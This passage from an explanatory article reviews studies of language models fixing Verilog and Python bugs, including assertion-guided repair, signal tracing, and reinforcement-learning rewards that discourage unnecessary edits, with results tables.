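state == ACTION && r_bus_msg == RFO_BCAST && hit
    |-> ##1 state == WAIT_FOR_RESP && r_invalidate == 1
```

Whenever the conditions before the arrow hold, those after it must hold one clock cycle later. GPT-5.5 now found the inverted condition, explained why the copy stayed valid, and restored `if (hit)`.

The assertion comes close to giving the bug's location, though the researchers point out that nobody explicitly told the model where the bug was. The assertion names a state, a message and a signal that together point to one branch of the code, and it specifies the correct outcome for that branch.

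### Results by bug type and module

The researchers had a language model insert 59 bugs, one at a time, in a separate conversation. GPT-5.5 fixed 28 from the code alone and another 30 after seeing the failed assertions. That makes 58 of 59, or 98 percent. (The paper's text gives 29 for the second stage, but its table of results contains 30.)

| Type of bug | Fixed from code alone | Fixed with failed assertions | Not fixed |
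|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong clock edge | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Arithmetic operator | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Comparison operator | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Condition of an `if` | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Logical operator | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 exchanged | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Swapped signals | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong range of bits | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong constant | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Misplaced `else` | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The model may be able to spot a wrong clock edge without knowing what the circuit does, because the error looks odd to anyone who knows Verilog. But a wrong constant often looks as plausible as the right one, and these prompts didn't describe the circuit. The assertions supplied some of that information.

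Longer modules weren't harder in this test:

| Module | Lines | Fixed from code alone | Fixed with failed assertions | Not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence controller | 171 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| L2 bus interface | 254 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| L2 cache controller | 276 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| L1 bus interface | 315 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Snooper | 322 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| L1 cache controller | 381 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

The 93 percent for "multi-line" bugs comes from a narrower test than the name suggests. The researchers put eight separate bugs of different types into each of two modules, and GPT-5.5 fixed 15 of the 16. It left a wrong condition in the snooper, so it fully repaired only one module. In the short coherence controller, with two to four bugs at a time, it fixed all 47.

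Chance may have influenced which stage fixed a bug. In the coherence controller, a logical, a comparison and a condition bug each needed assertions when inserted separately, but when all three types were present together, GPT-5.5 fixed one bug of each type using only the code. The results also list the snooper's condition bug as fixed without assertions, so the `hit` example presumably comes from a different bug or run.

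### Assertions or another attempt?

In the second stage, the model gets assertions, but it also gets a second attempt and is told at the start of the prompt that its earlier solution was incorrect. Das and colleagues didn't test a second attempt without assertions, or a first attempt with them.

More attempts alone probably wouldn't have fixed 30 of the remaining 31 bugs. In *ChipBench*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 repair Verilog modules with inserted bugs. It succeeded 43.6 percent of the time with one attempt and 57.1 percent with five, so the four extra attempts fixed only about a quarter of what was left. GPT-5 is an older model and the bugs were different, but a quarter is far below 30 out of 31. The results by bug type also favour the assertions, since all 12 wrong constants and misplaced `else` branches needed the second stage.

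Hossain and colleagues come closer to separating the effect of feedback from that of extra attempts, because all their prompts allowed several rounds. Telling the models in later rounds which check their previous attempt had failed raised the number of runs with a checked repair from 45 to 51 of 63. GPT-5.5 repaired two more designs and Grok 4.6 four more, while Claude Sonnet repaired the same number. The runs with this feedback also used somewhat more tokens, so extra computation may explain part of the gain.

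The scoring in the RISC-V study may also favour the first stage. Das and colleagues count a first-stage patch as correct if it reduces the number of failed assertions, even if some still fail. They don't report undefined names at either stage. All the bugs were in `always` blocks, where Verilog doesn't create wires for undeclared names, so a fix that invented a signal there should have failed to compile.

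### The earlier line-by-line method

In *LLM-assisted Bug Identification and Correction for Verilog HDL*, Qayyum, Jha and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to correct about 60 percent of the bugs in five hardware modules. Das and colleagues criticise this earlier method for giving the model only the buggy line, which they say assumes that somebody has already found the bug.

*From Bugs to Fixes*, an earlier workshop paper by the same group (Qayyum, Hassan and colleagues), describes a different procedure. For each line of the file, software finds the most similar passage in the circuit's specification and asks a model whether the line has a bug. If the resulting file fails its tests, the software adds up to three neighbouring lines on each side, then has the model break long expressions into simpler parts. The model sees very little code at once, but nobody needs to know the buggy line beforehand.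 The abstract of the 2025 article also mentions fetching additional lines to locate bugs, which suggests the criticism is at least partly mistaken.

The workshop paper does show what can go wrong when a model sees only the buggy line. One bug was in a timer from OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, where a comparison should have used `>=` instead of `<=`. In outline, the model's patch was:

```
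correct   wdog_incr & (count >= threshold)
patch     wdog_incr & (count >= threshold) & ~low_power_mode
```

The model corrected the comparison but also added a signal, `low_power_mode`, that wasn't in the line it had received. The specification passage mentioned a low-power mode, and another line of the timer uses `sleep_mode_i` for sleep, so `low_power_mode` is probably an undefined name that the model made from the specification's wording. This addition spoils an otherwise correct repair and is the same kind of error as adding `carry_in` to the adder.

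In another OpenTitan module, the model received a line that used `||` instead of `&&`. It kept the wrong operator and added three signals that weren't in the line, including `csrng_ready`. When the prompt also included the two lines before and after the buggy line, the model corrected the operator and added nothing. The two lines after it used `&&` in almost the same expression, so the model could copy the pattern. However, the printed prompt has the comment `// mutation` on the buggy line, which would have given away the bug's location if the model received it.

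Of 30 inserted bugs, the workshop method fixed 13 with the specification passages and 25 after adding lines and splitting expressions. The other five all involved incorrect constants, the type of bug that GPT-5.5 fixed only after it was given assertions. Qayyum and colleagues suggest that the specification may not have contained the correct values.

Das and colleagues describe their first stage as an implementation of the earlier method, but that stage gives the model a whole block at once and no specification. Their results therefore don't show that assertions work better than the line-by-line search. Their method also needs to be given the bug's location, though less precisely. They assume that an engineer has already traced the bug to a region of 200 to 300 lines, which is often most of the file in these modules.

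### Following wrong values back to their source

A simulator can record the value of every signal over time. Adding this complete record, called a waveform, to the prompt doesn't reliably help. When Yu and colleagues did this, repair improved in eight comparisons and got worse in 13. Other systems analyse the signals first and give the model a shorter account.

The localiser built by Javidnia and colleagues tests guesses about individual signals. Suppose the averaging module's adder still subtracts. With inputs 5 and 3, `sum` is 2 and the average is 1 instead of 4. A small model predicts that `sum` should be 8, and the software forces that value and reruns the simulation. The average becomes 4, so the division works and the fault must be in the code that produces `sum`. A wrong prediction can also pass this test. Forcing `sum` to 9 would give 4 too, because Verilog drops the remainder, though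 the location would still be right.

*VeriPilot*, from June 2026, describes a system that takes the expected values from a reference design, a Python program that behaves correctly. The system matches Python variables to Verilog signals by their names, connections and values over time. It then works backwards from the first wrong output to the earliest signals that differ from their matching Python variables, and continues until it reaches signals that agree. The code in between is the suspicious region. The repair prompt contains this region and the corresponding Python code.

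The researchers tested the two kinds of evidence separately. Every prompt contained the specification and the mismatched outputs. The table shows the percentage of bugs repaired in Strider, a collection of 57 bugs, and in CVDP, a harder collection whose percentages correspond to 35 tasks.

| Bugs | Model | No further evidence | Location | Reference code | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strider | GPT-3.5 | 43.9 | 56.1 | 64.9 | 70.2 |
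| Strider | GPT-4o | 79.0 | 84.2 | 89.5 | 91.2 |
| Strider | GPT-5 | 84.2 | 87.7 | 91.2 | 93.0 |
| CVDP | GPT-3.5 | 34.3 | 42.9 | 48.6 | 51.4 |
| CVDP | GPT-4o | 57.1 | 68.6 | 80.0 | 85.7 |
| CVDP | GPT-5 | 74.3 | 82.9 | 88.6 | 91.4 |

Giving the model the bug's location helped in every row of the results, but giving it the reference code helped more. Once the model had the reference code, adding the location let it repair only one to three more bugs. This is probably because the model can find the error by comparing the buggy code with the reference code, then copy the correct behaviour. The paper calls the location "ground-truth" in one passage and a suspicious region in another, so it is unclear whether the results with a location used a perfect location or the system's own prediction.

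The researchers say that giving the model the bug's location also stops it from rewriting correct logic, but they didn't measure this. They also didn't count undefined names, which reference code might introduce because a Python variable may have no Verilog signal of the same name.

A reference program can also point to the wrong location. In a counter called `counter6bit`, the Python program stores one binary number, while the circuit stores each decimal digit separately. Many of the circuit's signals have no counterpart in Python, so the system can match the wrong ones and report a false difference. All four Strider bugs that GPT-5 failed to repair with both kinds of evidence are in this design. On CVDP, the system found useful locations for the remaining failures, but the repairs needed large changes. In a Montgomery multiplication circuit, for example, it narrowed the search from 151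 lines to 26, but the repair required new submodules and pipeline stages.

### Starting from several possible locations

If a predicted location may be wrong, a system can treat it as one hypothesis among several. *R3A* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2025) splits the program into fragments and uses a separate model call to estimate how likely each fragment is to be related to the failure, without using a specification. The repair agent then starts from two states, one with the most suspicious locations in its prompt and one with none, so it can still look elsewhere if the suggestions are wrong.

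Each state $s$ consists of the current code and the conversation so far. The software gives it a score $f(s)$ and chooses which state to continue with probability

$$P(s) = \frac{e^{f(s)}}{\sum_{s'} e^{f(s')}}.$$

Passing more tests raises the score, while compilation errors and repeated patches lower it. The software is therefore less likely to continue from a version in which an undefined name stops compilation. The system also checks for undriven wires. That check would catch the disconnected `sum` in the averaging module when a model invents `sum_out`.

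With DeepSeek-V3, the system repaired 29 of 32 bugs in at least one of ten runs. Five of those 29 needed no repair, because four had no effect and the testbench didn't expose the fifth. Excluding those five, it repaired 24 of 27.

Luo and colleagues also ran the same search without the suggested locations. The version with locations was more reliable overall, but they show the comparison only as a chart. On two bugs the suggestions slightly lowered the success rate, which they attribute to judging fragments with too little context. In another case the suggestions missed the fault, and the agent found it from the waveform. They also report that the locations saved time, but their printed figures are 259 seconds with locations and 213 without.

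### When the symptom is in the wrong file

In most of these experiments, the prompt contained the faulty module. The agents in *HWE-Bench* received a bug report and an entire hardware project, so they had to find the right file themselves. In the failed attempts the researchers examined, agents often edited the file where the failure appeared instead of the one that caused it.

One bug made the Ibex processor report illegal instructions incorrectly. The agents repeatedly edited the controller, where the symptom appeared in the simulation logs, but the fault was in the fetch stage, which forwarded the wrong instruction data. In XiangShan, a larger processor, agents rewrote the module that translates memory addresses, although the developers' fix was a small change to a definition in another file. Agents that search for words from the bug report are especially prone to editing the wrong code,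 because the report describes the symptom.

These edits treat working code as faulty, much like GPT-5.5's first reply about the snooper. The study doesn't count undefined names.

A failed assertion could mislead a model in the same way. In the snooper, the assertion described the branch that contained the bug. An assertion about Ibex's controller would point the model to the controller, even though the wrong data came from the fetch stage. Tracing signals backwards suits such bugs better, as long as the trace continues across module boundaries. In their survey, Zheng and colleagues make a related distinction between finding suspicious code and working out how it produced the failure.

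The cause of a bug can be as hard to find in a small project as in a large one. Rocket Chip has about 47,000 lines of code and OpenTitan about 1.5 million, but the best agent repaired 62.5 percent of the bugs in Rocket Chip and 64.1 percent in OpenTitan. More than 40 percent of Rocket Chip's bugs involved configuration or connections between components, compared with 20 to 25 percent in the other projects. When a clock problem appeared in Rocket Chip's boot memory, most agents changed only that module, while the developers had restructured five connected components.

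The study also measured the share of each agent's edited files that the developers had also changed. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 93 percent and GPT-5.4 averaged 62 percent, yet GPT-5.4 repaired more bugs, 295 compared with 284. Most of GPT-5.4's extra edits were to related tests, configuration files and generated copies of the code, so its lower figure doesn't mean it was worse at finding bugs.

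## Training models to make smaller edits in Python and Verilog

*QiMeng-PRepair*, from April 2026, changes the model rather than adding evidence such as locations, assertions or signal traces to its prompt. The researchers used their method, PRepair, to train small models to fix bugs while changing as little of the program as possible, and tested them on 164 Python and 352 Verilog bugs. The prompt contains the faulty program and a description of the problem, but not the bug's location. The model rewrites the whole file, so it has to copy a line correctly to leave it unchanged.

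### Edit cost and fix-at-p

To measure the size of a repair, the researchers count the lines one has to insert, delete or replace to turn the faulty program $X$ into the repaired program $Y$. The smallest such number is $D(X,Y)$. Dividing it by the number of lines in the faulty program gives the edit cost:

$$D_{\text{EC}}(X,Y) = \frac{D(X,Y)}{|X|}.$$

They strip comments and formatting first, so that a new comment doesn't count as an edit.

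Their second measure, fix-at-p, combines size with correctness. A model's repair $Y'$ counts only if it passes the tests and costs at most $p$ times as much as the reference fix $Y$:

$$\frac{D_{\text{EC}}(X,Y')}{D_{\text{EC}}(X,Y)} \le p.$$

Putting the number of such repairs into the pass@k formula, in place of the number that pass the tests, gives fix_p@k. Suppose a 20-line program has one wrong line, and three different repairs all pass the tests:

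| Repair | Edit cost | Multiple of the reference | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the wrong line | 0.05 | 1 | pass, fix-at-1, fix-at-2 |
| Also adds an unnecessary check | 0.10 | 2 | pass, fix-at-2 |
| Replaces 12 lines | 0.60 | 12 | pass |

If, of a model's ten attempts, three are of the first kind, two are of the second, two are of the third and three fail, then its pass@1 is 0.7, its fix-at-2 is 0.5 and its fix-at-1 is 0.3, each for a single attempt.

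The researchers acknowledge that changing one line out of three has the same edit cost as changing 10 out of 30, although the second change takes more work to review. Fix-at-p does not have this weakness, because the program's length cancels out of its ratio.

### Why rewarding only correctness leads to rewriting

The researchers started from two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and 7B, and used a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The model writes eight repairs of the same program, and software gives each a reward $R_i$. Training then makes a repair more or less likely according to its advantage, which compares its reward with those of the whole group:

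$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

The usual reward is 1 if the repair passes the tests and 0 if it fails. In the 20-line program, a repair that replaces one line and a repair that replaces 12 would have the same advantage if both pass. If all eight repairs pass, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the group, even if most of the repairs were needless rewrites.

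This explains why nothing keeps edits small, but not why they grow. They plausibly grow because rewriting lets the model avoid looking for the bug. The prompt describes the problem, so the model can solve it afresh, and in Jha's experiment new programs passed more than twice as often as repairs at the suspicious lines. Whenever the only passing repairs in a group are rewrites, training reinforces rewriting. But rewriting can't have been the better strategy overall in every model. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 repairs for each of several thousand Python tasks from two untrained Qwen3.5 models, and smaller edits were slightly more likely to pass (a correlation of 0.13 or 0.14).

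The table shows the results for the 7B model in percent. The last row uses PRepair's revised reward.

| Training | Python pass@1 | Python fix-at-1 | Verilog pass@1 | Verilog fix-at-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.28 | 60.67 | 57.36 | 36.70 |
| Reward for correctness only | 89.82 | 47.44 | 68.37 | 8.49 |
| Reward for correct, small edits | 91.19 | 81.62 | 68.66 | 68.11 |

On Verilog, rewarding correctness alone raised pass@1 by 11 points but cut fix-at-1 by more than three quarters. The share of passing repairs that were as small as the reference fix fell from almost two in three to one in eight. Python results changed in the same direction but by less. As training continued, the edit cost rose above 0.6, equivalent to changing more than 12 lines of a 20-line program.

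The evidence from newer models is less clear-cut. When Zhan and colleagues rewarded Qwen3.5-4B only for correctness, its average edit grew from 3.94 to 8.28 lines during training. On new bugs, however, the trained model changed slightly fewer lines than the untrained one, 13.8 compared with 15.3. The share of changed lines that were needed for the fix fell from 35.8 to 30.0 percent, and it also fell in the two larger models they trained.

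### A small penalty for larger edits

PRepair's reward still depends mainly on the tests, but it separates small correct repairs from large ones in three steps:

1. **Accuracy threshold.** The software computes the share of the eight repairs that pass. It applies a penalty only if this share is at least 0.8, which means at least seven of the eight. Otherwise the rewards stay at 1 and 0.
2. **Comparison of correct repairs.** For each passing repair, it takes the edit cost, subtracts the average for the passing repairs and divides by their standard deviation. A function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 turns the result into a penalty $P_i$, which is larger for larger edits.
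3. **Bound on the penalty.** A passing repair receives

$$R_i = 1 - \beta P_i, \qquad \beta = 0.05,$$

so its reward lies between 0.95 and 1. A failing repair receives 0, however small it is.

Suppose that seven of eight repairs to the 20-line program pass, and that six of the seven replace one line while the other replaces 12. The six small repairs each receive a reward of about 0.98, the 12-line rewrite about 0.95 and the failed repair 0. The failure lowers the group's average, so the rewrite still has a positive advantage of about 0.3, compared with 0.4 for the small repairs, and training makes all seven more likely.

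If the eighth repair also succeeds by replacing one line, the small repairs have an advantage of about 0.4 and the rewrite has one of about −2.6. The rewards have hardly changed, but GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which is now tiny. When every repair passes, β cancels out of the advantage, so a penalty of at most five percent can have a large effect on the model's edits.

The reward needs only the faulty program and tests, not a reference fix. To get enough faulty programs, the researchers had the model insert bugs into correct ones. They took 32 faulty versions of each program, kept the four that differed most from one another, and discarded any that still passed the tests. This produced 10,242 Python and 11,200 Verilog examples.

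With this reward, the 7B model reached 68.66 percent pass@1 and 68.11 percent fix-at-1 on Verilog, so nearly every passing repair was as small as the reference. On Python, about nine in ten passing repairs were that small.

The accuracy threshold seems to have contributed little. When the researchers removed it on Python and penalised larger correct edits in every group, the 7B model scored 90.73 percent on pass@1 and 81.74 percent on fix-at-1, almost the same as with the threshold. The size of the penalty mattered more, as raising β from 0.05 to 0.25 lowered the two scores to 88.78 and 77.93 percent.

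Training a model to make smaller edits can also make its attempts less varied. The PRepair version of the 3B model produced much better single attempts than the untrained version, but it gained less from trying again. With ten attempts, it solved 81.09 percent of the Python problems, while the untrained version solved 86.48 percent.

In October, Zhan and colleagues tested the same reward on three newer Qwen models, using only Python. Compared with rewarding correctness alone, it cut the 4B model's average edit from 13.8 lines to 3.7, but it also lowered the pass rate from 55.1 to 53.3 percent for the 4B model and from 63.9 to 59.3 percent for the 9B model. The 27B model's pass rate rose by one percentage point. The researchers reused the settings that had worked best for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, so tuning them for the newer models might have recovered some of the loss.

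Their own reward gives credit for the changed lines that a fix needs. The software takes the model's edit for one bug, applies the reference fixes for any others, and runs the tests. If the tests pass, it looks for the smallest part of the edit that still works. This reward brought the average edit down to 3.0 lines while keeping the pass rates of the 4B and 9B models at 55.3 and 62.5 percent, close to the rates when only correctness was rewarded. Unlike PRepair's reward, this one requires a reference fix for every training bug.

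### Asking for minimal changes

Adding a sentence to the prompt takes much less work than training. The PRepair paper tested this by asking each model to "make minimal changes to the buggy code". The table shows the percentages before and after adding this instruction.

| Model | Python pass@1 | Python fix-at-1 | Verilog pass@1 | Verilog fix-at-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.51 → 86.89 | 52.20 → 62.56 | 69.52 → 55.99 | 2.30 → 22.13 |
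| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.73 → 92.20 | 44.88 → 63.78 | 56.65 → 68.01 | 19.06 → 42.33 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 86.28 → 87.23 | 60.67 → 66.52 | 57.36 → 57.07 | 36.70 → 38.00 |

The instruction raised fix-at-1 in every row and improved Gemini's Verilog repairs on both measures, but it lowered GPT-4's pass@1 on Verilog by 13.53 points. With ten attempts, the loss was only about five points. The paper doesn't explain the drop. One possible reason is that GPT-4 had mostly been writing new modules from the description, since only about 3 percent of its passing Verilog repairs were originally as small as the reference. When told to keep the existing code, it had to find the bug, which it may have been worse at.

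Newer models usually handle requests to preserve the original code better, at least in Python. When Zhu and colleagues asked models to keep as much of that code as possible, excess editing fell in all 50 combinations of model and settings they tested, and Pass@1 rose by 2.3 points on average. Excess edits by GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort fell by nearly half.

Models still make many unnecessary changes when told to edit minimally. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1-Codex, given this instruction, passed the tests in 76.1 percent of cases, but only 39.7 percent of the lines it changed were necessary. Without the instruction, that share was below 20 percent. Giving models the tests and error messages over several attempts raised their pass rates but did not make their edits more precise.

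### Whether the model learns to locate bugs

The PRepair researchers claim that their training gives the model an "implicit error localization ability", meaning that it learns to change the right line without being told where the bug is. In *Less is More*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead trained one model to mark suspicious lines and a second to repair the program using those marks.

Some evidence supports the claim that training improves the model's ability to find bugs. A repair that passes the tests after changing a single line must have changed a suitable line, and the trained model produces many more such repairs. But the untrained model may already have been able to find the line and rewritten the rest of the program as well, in which case training reduced unnecessary rewriting without improving the model's ability to find bugs.

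The main direct evidence is a picture of the model's attention for one Python function, `closest_integer`. The function should round halves away from zero, but two lines round them toward zero. The PRepair model swapped `floor` and `ceil` in those lines and kept the rest. The model trained only for correctness rewrote the function and introduced new errors. While writing its answer, the PRepair model attended more to the buggy lines than the other model.

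One would expect this from a model that copies the program, because it has to attend to each line it reproduces, whether or not the line is faulty. A model writing a new function has less need to attend to the old one. The comparison would be more informative if both models had produced the same repair, or if the researchers had compared attention to buggy and correct lines across many programs.

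In *Where's the Bug?*, Stein, Wayne and colleagues (2025) trained a small attention layer on a language model's internal states to distinguish buggy programs from correct ones. They then added up the layer's attention to each line and picked the line with the highest total. Across eight collections of bugs, this was the buggy line 35 percent of the time on average. Using this method on Qwen before and after PRepair training would be a proper test of whether the training added information about the bug's location to the model's internal states.

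The repair scores give mixed support for the claim that the revised reward makes models better at finding Verilog bugs. If it did, the 7B model trained with it should have fixed more bugs than the one trained only for correctness, but their pass@1 differed by only 0.29 points. With ten attempts, the untrained 7B model and both trained ones solved about 73 percent. Training made success on the first attempt more likely without much expanding the set of bugs the model could fix. The 3B model supports the claim better, with a Verilog pass@1 of 52.64 percent with the revised reward and 47.90 percent with a reward for correctness alone.

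The researchers also trained models on one language and tested them on the other. After training on Python for correctness alone, Verilog pass@1 fell from 57.12 to 48.81 percent. With the revised reward, pass@1 stayed stable and fix-at-1 improved. The researchers take this as a sign that the model had learned to locate errors, but a general habit of leaving code alone would also carry over between languages. When Zhu and colleagues trained a 4B model to make small edits in Python and tested it on real Java bugs, its average edit shrank from 51.9 to 35.3 tokens, while its pass rate fell only from 7.4 to 7.0 percent. Zhu and colleagues also got nearly the full effect by training a small set of added weights, and they describe minimal editing as a preference rather than a new coding skill.

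A model can even name the buggy line and still over-edit. Zhan and colleagues searched the models' written reasoning for exact quotations of the buggy lines. The 9B model trained only for correctness quoted all of them in 78 percent of tasks, compared with 71 percent for the version trained with their own reward. Yet 41.7 percent of its changed lines were necessary, compared with 67.9 percent for the other model. At 4B the order was reversed, with 40 and 67 percent, so a reward for precise edits may help smaller models to find bugs. (Quoting a line also doesn't mean that the model has recognised it as faulty.)

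A change in how the models edit explains most of these results. Better bug localisation may also have contributed in the smaller models, but the evidence from attention is too weak to establish this.

### Comparing Python with Verilog

The 7B model's fix-at-1 was 13 points lower on Python and 28 points lower on Verilog when training rewarded only correctness. The two test sets differ in several ways besides language, so the larger difference on Verilog doesn't show that Verilog makes models rewrite more.

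The Python bugs come from HumanEvalFix, where people inserted faults into the solutions of 164 short exercises. The exercises have been public since 2021, so a model may have memorized the correct code. For Verilog, the researchers had models insert faults into designs from the QiMeng-CodeV-R1 collection. Of the 352 bugs, 137 involve wrong signal widths, such as declaring the adder's nine-bit `total` with eight bits. The Python set has no equivalent category. The Verilog bugs were also harder for the untrained 7B model, which fixed 57 percent of them on its first attempt, compared with 86 percent of the Python bugs.

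The training data also differ. The Verilog training and test bugs come from the same collection, and models inserted all of them. The Python model was trained on LeetCode exercises with model-made bugs, then tested on human-made bugs in different exercises. The closer match between training and test bugs in Verilog could be one reason why PRepair's Verilog repairs were almost always minimal.

It probably doesn't explain the larger drop under the correctness reward, though. Even when the model had trained only on Python, its Verilog fix-at-1 fell from 36.38 to 10.88 percent, nearly as far as after Verilog training. Something about the Verilog test must matter, but it could be the language, the kinds of bug or the designs. One could separate these by writing the same small algorithms in both languages, inserting matching bugs and training on equally similar examples.

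### What smaller edits do for false bugs and invented names

A model that edits less might also leave correct code alone more often, unlike the models that damaged working C++ programs. Zhan and colleagues gave their models 1,512 correct Python programs and told them the code was buggy. The untrained 27B model returned 31.1 percent of the programs unchanged. Training for correctness lowered this to 26.9 percent, while training with PRepair's reward raised it to 44.4 percent.

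But the PRepair version broke 16.6 percent of the programs, compared with 12.6 percent for the version trained only for correctness. It edited fewer programs, but about three in ten of its edits did damage, compared with one in six for the other version. Even a small edit to correct code can easily do harm, because it changes something that works. When the prompt instead asked whether there was a bug and allowed the model to return the code unchanged, the untrained 4B and 9B models left more programs alone than the PRepair versions did.

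Over-editing and inventing names are different problems, and PRepair's penalty for large edits wouldn't discourage a model from using an undefined name. Adding `carry_in` to the adder changes only one line, as the correct fix does, and PRepair compares edit sizes only among repairs that pass the tests. The faulty repair would earn a reward of 0, just as it would if the reward measured correctness alone.

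The training could still reduce invented code indirectly. A model that writes fewer new lines has fewer chances to use an undefined name, and it has to copy the old lines accurately because any miscopied line counts as an edit. *PAFT* (2026) explicitly trains models on Java bugs to reproduce the code that the fix leaves unchanged. *QiMeng-PRepair* provides some evidence that its models also copy more. It speeds up generation by using the faulty program as a draft of the answer and accepting each stretch that matches what the model would have written. On Verilog, the accepted share of the draft was 50 percent before training, 60 percent after training with the revised reward, and 26 percent after training that rewarded only correctness.

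None of these training studies counts undefined names, although the `default_nettype none` check would work on PRepair's failed Verilog repairs.
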